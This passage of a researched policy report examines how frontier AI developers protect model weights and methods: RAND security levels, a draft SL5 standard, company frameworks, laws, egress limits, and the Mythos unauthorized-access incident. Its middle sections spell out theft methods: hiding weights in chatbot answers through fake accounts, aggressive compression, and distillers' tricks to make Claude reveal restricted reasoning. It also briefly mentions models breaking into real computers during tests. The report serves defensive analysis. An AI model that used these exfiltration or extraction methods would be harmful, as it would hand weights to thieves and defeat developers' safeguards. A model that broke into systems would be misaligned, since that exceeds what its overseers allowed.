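This assumes that the layers fail independently, which is hard to arrange. An administrator with too many permissions, or a broken encryption method that several layers share, could let the state through several layers at once. Broken encryption became a less remote possibility in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies threatened some existing encryption, though officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

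### A standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND said that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from government security agencies. A non-profit task force has been working on the problem since March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on their present path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The task force wants American developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

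The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) appeared in March 2026. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many organisations with high security needs already use the catalogue, so the draft only has to state what SL5 changes. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, which range from access control and staff vetting to buildings and supply chains.

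Many entries in the government catalogue contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires two people to authorise certain actions, which the organisation chooses. Under the draft, developers should concentrate on actions that involve the protected models or the keys that encrypt them, and for operations on the weights, one of the two people must hold the highest of five internal clearances. A developer that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to change.

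The draft covers only measures that a company must plan years ahead, and leaves quicker ones to later versions. The most obvious example is buildings, for which the draft borrows the US rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. These require unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and shielding against stray radio signals that could reveal what the machines inside are doing. Builders have to include most of these features in the original design.

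**Chips** take just as long. SL5 requires AI chips that protect a model even from an attacker who controls the surrounding computer or has physical access to the hardware. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and makers of commercial chips don't design against physical attack. A developer that wants these protections has to persuade a chipmaker to include them while the chip is still being designed.

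**Staff** may be the hardest part. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people would always have to be present. A data centre has a lot of technicians, so the developer would have to vet many people thoroughly before it could open. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet people well enough to find a foreign spy, and list this among their open questions. Under the draft, the company clears its own staff and its chief security officer or a site manager approves the building, whereas in a government programme the state does both.

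The task force thinks a developer that does the slow work early should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The institute's page gives a range of three to six months. The draft thus works as a contingency plan in which the company pays now for buildings and chips that it may never need, and puts off the most disruptive working rules until it thinks the danger justifies them. The weak point is the timing of the decision, because a company that waits for clear evidence that its models can do AI research by themselves may go six months without SL5 protection just when the weights are worth most.

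Belief in AGI is the best explanation for this effort. The draft describes the main user of SL5 as a developer close to fully automated AI research, and the threat from criminal gangs would not justify radio shielding. Staff from both leading companies helped with the draft, including OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO. But the draft is not binding, and helping to write a standard is much easier for a company than following it.

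### Where OpenAI and Anthropic are now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the account, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well short of what would stop a state like China, Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

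A single security level for a whole company is a rough judgement. Nobody certifies these levels, and RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It warns that experts will dispute whether a real system meets them. A developer also runs several systems, and the one that serves customers may be more secure than the one where researchers experiment.

Anthropic has described its own weaknesses, which is better evidence than anonymous sources. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods. It added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the required level. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders, so Anthropic's admitted weakness against the more capable ones is enough to suggest that it is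 somewhat below SL3.

SL3 calls for continuous monitoring of anyone who handles the weights, but Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, according to a passage from the same report quoted by rud.is (2026), a security blog. The report also describes an incident involving suppliers, whose security at SL3 should match the developer's own. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026, after it had been open for several weeks. To its credit, the company contained it within 90 minutes, and it found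 that nobody had taken any weights.

Much less is public about OpenAI. The evidence that it is at the same level comes from the Financial Times' two sources and from Rosen. OpenAI may not share the particular weaknesses that Anthropic has described in its own security.

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies the press reported. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic agreed that defending against advanced state attacks would take more investment, and called this a national security task that companies and government must share. A spokesperson said the company had recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers, as ynet's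 *חשש בארה"ב* reports. The Financial Times account contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen a model from either company.

Anne Neuberger, who has run intelligence operations for the National Security Agency and served as a deputy national security adviser, was less willing to share the blame. She told the newspaper that the labs "could do a lot more" and that someone should require them to. Rosen stressed what the government could add, such as classified assessments of the threat. The two positions are compatible, because companies can monitor all of their own staff without classified briefings but probably need them to learn which suppliers a foreign service has penetrated.

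### What the companies have promised

Most frontier developers publish a framework that ties their precautions to what their models can do. The table gives the July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework and the 2025 versions of the others.

| Developer and framework | Security target | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Keep or improve its present protections. Recommends stronger ones to the whole industry for models that can replace scarce weapons experts or automate research | Around SL3 for itself, SL4 for the industry |
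| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Layered controls for models with "High" capability. For "Critical" models, halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Recommended levels that rise with the model's abilities | SL2 for help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for greatly speeding up AI research, SL4 for automating it |
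| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Access for a small group and protection against hacking, at the highest risk as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | None stated |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI), *Risk Management Framework* | Prevent theft by a motivated attacker who is not a state | About SL3 |

None of the five sets SL5 as a target. Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to check against RAND's scale, but it presents its levels as recommendations for the whole field. It also argues that one company's security is worth much less if others don't match it. Meta could use its qualification about what is commercially practicable to excuse almost any shortfall.

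Anthropic's framework has changed the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the May 2025 version, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. For models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, those measures included protection against theft by states. Version 3, from February 2026, separated Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only as an industry-wide recommendation, and the company writes that it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally. It does promise to pursue ambitious security research projects and to keep detailed logs of all critical development work, which it will use AI to search for signs of spying or sabotage.

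The company argues that risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stops to improve its defences while the others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the technology advances. That is a reasonable argument against a unilateral halt in training. It is a weaker reason to give up a security target, since a thief who fails to steal Anthropic's weights is worse off whatever OpenAI does. The argument justifies giving up the target only if meeting it requires a halt, or if the thief can easily get an equally good model elsewhere.

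The security level Anthropic recommends also doesn't match its stated goal. Anthropic says that once AI can automate research, developers should be able to show that even teams backed by top-tier states would gain little from stealing weights. It suggests SL4 as the likely level. By RAND's definitions, SL4 stops most of these states' standard operations, and only SL5 is meant to stop their top-priority ones. A model that can improve itself would surely be a top priority. Anthropic allows that the level depends on who the strongest attackers are, and that countries that join a credible safety agreement need not count as threats to each other's weights. On that view, a treaty could lower the level of security a developer needs.

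Anthropic had already narrowed its promises once. In May 2025, eight days before it put a set of protections called ASL-3 into effect with Claude Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats those protections had to stop. ASL-3 is the company's own standard and requires less than RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that stage was large numbers of people misusing a model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger. That may well be true of the threat it had in mind, which was small groups seeking help with weapons. But the timing suggests that the company adjusted the requirement to what it could meet.

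### What the laws require

Three laws touch on the security of frontier models, and none of them names a RAND level.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to provide adequate cybersecurity for their models and the buildings that house them. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must write down which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others they should expect given what their models can do. The code exempts a model if a more capable one is already free to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the act up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

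California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a description of how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders, but the law lets each company choose the level of protection. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state. The theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft by a foreign intelligence service might never qualify. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about twelve minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate.

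New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, its security duty closely resembles California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Repeated violations can cost up to $3 million.

The European code therefore pushes signatories towards something like SL3, while the American laws mainly require companies to keep their own commitments. These legal duties can explain why developers try to stop criminals and insiders, but not yet why any of them are interested in SL4 or SL5. Penalties for broken commitments might even encourage companies to make vaguer ones. The third version of Anthropic's policy came out less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the company says it addresses that law's requirements in a separate document, so the law is a less likely reason for the change.

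### Would state-proof security stop training?

Defenders of the companies' position often argue that a developer could protect itself from states only by halting frontier training for months or years while its rivals carried on. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* argues that competitive pressure already pushes security aside, and notes that Anthropic acknowledged this pressure when it weakened its commitments.

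Waiting for SL5 halts a developer's training only if the company, or a law, forbids training until that level is reached. The necessary chips and buildings mostly don't exist yet, and even the task force, which is trying to speed up the work, is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Otherwise, a developer can keep training at its present security level while it prepares. RAND recommends this approach for companies that have to move up several levels quickly, with the slowest measures started now alongside the easier ones.

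The lasting effect would be slower work. The draft standard forbids researchers to write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, so every program would have to pass tests and receive a digital signature before running there. Each group of those machines must stay within a single site, and large transfers between sites must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, as developers increasingly want to do. They suggest that each site could train separately and exchange updates by disk once a day, but call the idea speculative. It might suit some kinds of post-training, which now uses more of the leading companies' computing than pretraining does.

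Any estimate of how far tighter security would slow development is guesswork. RAND's experts disagreed most sharply about the measures that would reduce productivity, and Rosen also expects stronger protection to slow development. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a rough indication, but it also covered alignment work and left the company far from SL5.

A developer can judge how much delay to accept for security by comparing it with the lead it could lose to theft. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, a theft could erase that much of a leading American developer's lead. A twelve-month halt would set the developer back further than that, even if the theft were otherwise certain. But if stronger security slowed research by a tenth, the developer would lose only 1.2 months a year, which is worthwhile if it prevents a theft whose yearly chance is above about 17%. The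 threshold is lower if the thief would keep access and copy every later model too, or if the developer counts harm to others.

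## Keeping model weights from being stolen

A developer earns money from its model weights only while they are running on thousands of machines, so it cannot keep them locked away. During training, each chip in a large cluster holds part of the weights, and the cluster saves a full copy at intervals in case something breaks. Researchers load some of these copies for post-training and testing. The developer stores the finished version and then copies it to the servers that handle customers' requests, many of which are in other companies' data centres. A thief needs to steal only one of these copies. Most of the public evidence on how developers protect their weights comes from Anthropic.

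### From the training cluster to the customer

The training cluster is the easiest place to isolate because, although huge amounts of data and code go in, little has to come out except progress measurements and the model itself. The developer can therefore block all outgoing connections except those to approved destinations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists this default block among the results of a security drive that began in April 2026. The company also cut the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights. Standing access is always on, so a hacker who steals the password of someone who has it can open the files at once. If employees have to request access for each task, the hacker must also make a request, which somebody may question. Automated accounts need the same treatment because backup and scheduling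 programs often have wide permissions, and a login by one of them in the middle of the night rarely looks suspicious.

By November 2026, Anthropic had also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur's account of an essay by Amodei. The company plans to move more research into similar environments, which would protect its methods as well as its weights.

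Stored weights are fairly simple to protect with encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is small enough for the developer to keep in a device that never reveals it and records every use. But chips cannot run an encrypted model at any useful speed, so an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights first. Anyone who controls that server can then read them from its memory.

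Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights while they are decrypted for use. The processor sets aside a region of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before any weights arrive, it computes a fingerprint of the software in that region and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. A separate key server checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs, and releases the decryption key only if both checks pass. The processor then decrypts the weights inside the protected region. If an intruder has added code to copy the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches the list and the server withholds the key.

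Confidential computing is especially useful on rented machines, because it also locks out the cloud company's technicians. It doesn't help if the approved program has a flaw that an attacker can exploit from outside, and it doesn't yet stop someone who can tamper with the chip itself. The specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important way to improve AI security. They put a "tamper-proof secure weight module", dedicated hardware for guarding weights, in eighth place, as something that still has to be designed.

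Employees sometimes have good reasons to move weights, so the developer also needs a way to authorise copying. Under two-person approval, the software copies the weights only after one employee requests it and a second confirms the request, so bribing or hacking one employee is not enough to get a copy approved. Anthropic said that the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025 included two-person approval for access to weights, along with limits on outgoing bandwidth.

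Requiring two people to approve access to model weights is based on the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. American rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon and require each of the two people to be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. The second requirement is much harder to copy in software. A guard can see a colleague open the wrong panel on a warhead, but an engineer who approves a long script may not notice the one line that sends a copy of the weights elsewhere. The approver may also be working in another city, which means one hacker with two stolen laptops can impersonate both people.

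The servers that answer customers are the hardest to protect, because they need usable weights and have to send data to strangers all day.

### How long the weights take to leave

The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights, which can take up terabytes for a frontier model, far more than a secret such as a password. An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave, which can make files this large slow to steal.

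In a hypothetical case, the weights fill 2 terabytes, an attacker already controls a machine that holds them, and all outgoing traffic passes through a device that caps the transfer rate. The time needed to copy the weights out is their size divided by that rate.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full 2 TB | Compressed 16 times, to 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours |
| 100 kB per second | 231 days | 14.5 days |

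The extra time helps only if the developer is monitoring for theft. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. It would catch the thief about 90% of the time over 231 days, but only about 14% of the time over 14.5 days. To get back to 90%, it would have to raise its daily chance of detection to about 15%, or lower the cap to about 6 kB per second, roughly the speed of a 1990s telephone modem. At 10 MB per second, a thief with compressed weights could finish overnight.

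A training cluster might be able to operate with its outgoing data capped at modem speed, but a popular chatbot could not. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. With 100 million users, that comes to 3 terabytes a day, more than the 2-terabyte model in the example. Sending all this text uncompressed would require a cap of about 35 MB per second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the weights in 16 hours.

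So the developer also has to check what is leaving. Answers to customers have a predictable format, and a server that does nothing but answer them can block everything else. A thief would then have to hide the weights inside ordinary answers, for example by choosing between synonyms so that each choice encodes a few bits, and collect them through fake customer accounts. Brown and colleagues give a formula for how many days this would take:

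*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *M* is the size of the model, *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression, *E* is the data each account receives per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The paper assumes a model of 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 terabytes), 200,000 fake accounts and an *s* of one tenth. If the service sends only text, stealing the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing them 32 times cuts that to 188 days. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, this compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from under 1% to 83%.

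Image output helps the thief even more than compression does. If each account also receives one image a day, outgoing data rises 51-fold, and the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four with it. Developers add images, voice and video because customers want them, but each makes an egress limit less effective. The paper suggests keeping the language model on servers physically separate from those that assemble images and sound, so that only text leaves the machines with the weights.

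These rough estimates assume that the daily chance of detection doesn't depend on how active the thief is, which is surely too generous to the thief. The 200,000 fake accounts look less far-fetched than they might have a few years ago, since CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the networks reselling illicit access to Claude control hundreds of thousands of them.

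### How far a thief could shrink a model

Developers normally compress a model to reduce the computation needed to run it, so the compressed version has to be fast and work immediately. A thief can instead accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues tested how much further this would let a thief compress the model.

The method divides each layer's weights into small groups, finds a limited set of typical groups, and replaces each real group with a reference to the nearest typical one. It then does the same to the remaining errors, up to four times. To recover the model, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the references and trains them a little more on ordinary text.

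For a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced storage from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. The paper reports this as 16-fold compression, though its figures give about 14-fold. The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used a billion tokens (word fragments) of text, a tiny fraction of the model's original training data. The same amount of training applied to random weights produced scores no better than guessing, so the compressed file did contain the model's knowledge.

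A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% (guessing would score about 25%). At 3 bits it scored 65.5%, no better than an existing compression method. However, the researchers gave this model only a twentieth as much repair training, so the result doesn't show that larger models compress badly. They suspect that larger models compress better. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the compressed weights stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits each, which would be 160-fold compression. But the researchers did not fully test what that model could still do, so compression of 100 times or more is a projection.

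The 16-fold column in the table is a reasonable worry for a frontier model, but not a measured result. The researchers measured exam scores for two models hundreds of times smaller than the 1.8-trillion-parameter model in their calculation, and a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a copy damaged by compression could still complete a day of programming work. Developers also commonly serve models already compressed by a factor of two or four. A thief who took one of those copies would start with a smaller file, but could not expect to shrink it by another factor of 16.

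The paper tests three ways of changing the weights themselves to make theft harder:

- Extra training can make weights less regular, and so harder to compress. It raised the size of the compressed model by only about 3% to 10%.
- The server can keep transforming its weights in ways that leave the answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. A thief can undo much of this with standard algebra, although rebuilding a whole model that way proved difficult.
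- The developer can hide a watermark in each copy that records where and when the copy was in use. Adding one to a layer takes a tenth of a second, and in the experiment it survived further training.

The paper favours the watermark because it is cheap and works, but it doesn't prevent theft. The researchers also didn't test it against a thief who was trying to remove it. The watermark would help most if a thief published or sold the weights. If an intelligence service ran the model privately, nobody else could check for it. To prevent theft, the paper recommends more conventional measures, including strict upload limits, monitoring and security features built into the chips.

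### Old flaws and other people's software

All these controls depend on software, and a flaw in the program that enforces an egress limit can make the limit ineffective. In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its systems. This work took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet certain criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company also expanded its monitoring of individual machines, so that staff could see unexpected behaviour as it happened, and made its internal services check each other's identity before exchanging data.

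Anthropic gave three reasons for the effort: its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers; its own AI agents had become too numerous for its existing monitoring; and it was adding infrastructure faster than it could secure it. None of these reasons depends on believing in AGI, since Mythos was already worth stealing as a hacking tool. Still, a company focused only on this year's revenue might have hesitated to stop most of its product development. Anthropic calls the effort proactive, and most of it came before the incidents the company disclosed in July, in which its models broke into real computers during tests. But the effort began shortly after an embarrassing leak of internal files in late March, so the leak may have influenced it.

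In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes his defence of the number as "representative of what AI-driven vulnerability discovery is finding across the industry". The blogger had seen results from other companies that scanned their software with Mythos, and thought 18,000 was nowhere near the highest. That is believable, but the count is of little use unless we know how many of the flaws could have helped someone reach the weights. An attacker with a similar model can also search for any flaws that remain.

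Anthropic has less control over the software it gets from others. A modern program relies on many packages written by strangers, and a malicious update to one of them can run with all the permissions of the program that uses it. Anthropic is replacing some of this outside software with code it writes in-house with Claude's help. Until recently, rewriting so much working software would have been too expensive to consider. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the work as part of a broader push to make the company's weights harder to steal.

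In-house code has its own risks. A private replacement lacks the many years of use and inspection by thousands of outsiders that a popular open package may have had. If Claude both writes the new code and checks it, it may overlook the same kind of mistake both times. Replacement probably still makes sense for the few programs that handle weights directly, because relying on fewer suppliers there gives attackers fewer ways in.

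Outsiders can see which measures Anthropic has listed, but not how well they would withstand a skilled attacker. Amodei has proposed that outside auditors test this by simulating attacks on the systems that protect developers' weights. The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked standards for top-tier simulated attacks second for cost-effectiveness.

### What has gone wrong so far

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the same day Anthropic announced that it would offer the model to a limited number of companies. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, and Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays its account. The group gathered information about unreleased AI models, and it showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof of its access.

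One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed the model's online address using details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other hackers had already compromised. A weakness in outside software used by one supplier therefore helped someone at another supplier reach a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

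The group reportedly avoided anything related to hacking and asked Mythos for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that its core systems or anything outside the contractor's environment had been affected. This appears to be the contractor incident described in Anthropic's August risk report. Nobody took any weights in that incident.

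Encryption and egress limits could not have stopped this, because the group used the model without copying it. The failures were more basic. A contractor's account could reach a model the contractor had no need to use, and a predictable name made the model easy to find. Anthropic's monitoring also missed about two weeks of regular use.

AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that the leak in late March happened because someone misconfigured the system Anthropic uses to publish web content, exposing internal documents that described Mythos as a step change in performance. Anthropic has also accidentally released some of its own source code. Neither leak is known to have included weights, but both could help an attacker. Internal documents reveal which models are worth stealing, and source code can reveal how a company's tools fit together. Anthropic presumably guards the restricted clusters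 very differently from its web publishing system, so the March mistake is not a fair measure of their security. But keeping a model's name and location secret is clearly a poor substitute for controlling access to its weights.

As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The size of the files alone would not prevent such a theft. Mercor's attackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes, twice the size of the model in the egress example.

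### Why a missing theft proves little

Nuclear plants also have to guard against theft, but they have a tool that AI developers lack. Because plutonium has mass, plant staff can keep accounts of it. At regular intervals, they add deliveries to the opening stock, subtract shipments, and compare the result with the amount they measure on site. The difference is called material unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

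Nuclear material accounts can reveal a loss that every other safeguard missed. In 2005, staff at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in England, inspected a sealed cell with cameras after finding a discrepancy in the plant's records. A broken pipe had been leaking unnoticed for months, releasing about 83,000 litres of radioactive liquid that contained about 160 kilograms of plutonium. Nothing had been stolen, but a theft would have caused a similar discrepancy.

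Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The developer can detect only the copying itself, from access records or outgoing traffic. If monitoring misses it, the developer may never have another chance to discover the theft.

Counting outgoing bytes is the nearest equivalent to weighing plutonium, and both can miss a theft that is small relative to the total. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, it cannot rule out the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure. In the egress example, a thief taking compressed weights at 100 kB per second would add 8.6 gigabytes to the day's traffic. Ordinary changes in demand could easily hide that on a text service with 100 million users, where it would be 0.3% of outgoing traffic. On an isolated training cluster, the same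 amount would stand out immediately. This is a good reason to keep the newest and most valuable models off public servers for as long as possible.

Nuclear guards also have more time to respond to a theft than people guarding model weights. Thieves who take plutonium still have to move it, hide it and build a weapon, and the police may recover it first. Someone who steals weights can make a hundred copies within the hour, so recovering one would achieve nothing. No theft of weights has been confirmed, which is mildly reassuring about criminals, because they would probably try to sell or ransom what they took. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence services, which would have strong reasons to keep a theft secret.

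### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, gets around all these controls because the distiller collects only answers that the service sends its users as legitimate traffic, and may well have paid for them. The volume is also small. If an average answer is 1,000 words long, 16 million answers take up about 100 gigabytes, a twentieth of the size of the model in the egress example.

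Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described the first large case the company made public. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and roughly 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven developers, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for several of them.

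| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

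Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these developers went through resellers. A reseller opens large numbers of accounts with false identities or stolen payment details and spreads the requests among them. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller switches to another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. In the February case, Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers for a model it had not yet released. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

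Distillers most want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because it shows a student model how to get to the answer. Anthropic restricts access to this reasoning, so distillers try to trick Claude into revealing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one developer that asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages, and another that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. According to Infobae, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. These customers thought they were using a Chinese model and didn't know that their questions were helping to train one.

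Anthropic also distils its own models, so these campaigns are illicit because they lacked permission and used fraud. The accusations come from Anthropic, which has an interest in making them because it wants tighter American controls on chip exports to China and uses distillation to argue that Chinese progress depends partly on copying. However, OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their models, and Anthropic says it traced some of the February accounts to specific researchers. Even if the totals are somewhat too high, the campaigns have clearly grown. The defences that Anthropic described in February did not stop campaigns at least ten times larger by summer.

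Newer defences seem to work much better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that they cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. The main addition is a classifier, a smaller program that detects and blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company says the system wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some in less than two hours, and stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which is a way to probe the protected reasoning.

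Anthropic admits that this may not last. It expects a permanent contest with distillers and had not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new system, according to CNN Chile. Blocked distillers can also switch to other models. When Zhipu found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were spoiling its results, it switched to an older Claude model and to one from another American developer. This gives rival developers a reason to cooperate, and in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft.

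Commercial interest is enough to explain most of this effort. Anthropic turned away a significant amount of paid traffic, but a company can reasonably give up some revenue now to protect much more later. Anthropic also presents distillation as a danger to the public, because copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

The surest defence against distillation is not to sell access to the model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. But anyone who can use a model can save its answers, and in April the people in the private forum had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic knew.

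## Limiting what employees know

A developer can keep its model's weights on secure servers and let staff use the model remotely. Its methods are harder to protect, because researchers have to know a method to improve it. Details end up on laptops, in chat messages, in slides for leadership and in the memory of everyone who attended a meeting about them. Developers therefore use compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need for their own task.

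### Why methods leak

An egress limit does not protect a secret that fits into a few sentences. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so even a connection limited to the speed of a 1990s modem could send it in half a second, and a thief who memorizes the page needs no connection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an algorithmic insight, 38 of which RAND's earlier study of weights covered. Five of the six new ones work because people can see, hear or remember an insight. A spy can watch a building from outside, hide a microphone inside it, read a screen over someone's shoulder, coax information out of an employee in conversation, or approach a former employee. In the sixth, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model later collects secrets for them.

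RAND asked 20 specialists how feasible each attack would be for attackers of different strengths. They thought even an amateur with $1,000 could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about human sources, particularly employees who accidentally give something away at a conference or a party. Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research, so the group probably knew more about theft than about how restrictions affect a research team.

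The researchers then compared the strength of each attack with that of the defences against it, and used the gaps to adjust their security levels. They did not audit any company. Some of the weaknesses they describe would remain even under strict rules. For example, it is hard to detect an employee whom a foreign state has trained and planted, or a leak through the company's own AI tools. A coding assistant that can read every team's code may reveal one team's method in a suggestion to another team's engineer. In 2025, security researchers showed that they could make GitHub's Copilot assistant reveal code and passwords from private projects. Leaks through AI tools are a bigger problem at a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code.

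### Five levels of secrecy

RAND's insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for model weights, and each level adds measures to those of the level below. The study illustrates them with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. At a company with no protections, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it to her laptop.

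| Level | Some of what it demands | What happens when Chen asks |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Ordinary good security, with monitoring of important devices | She logs in and reads the full recipe in the other team's files |
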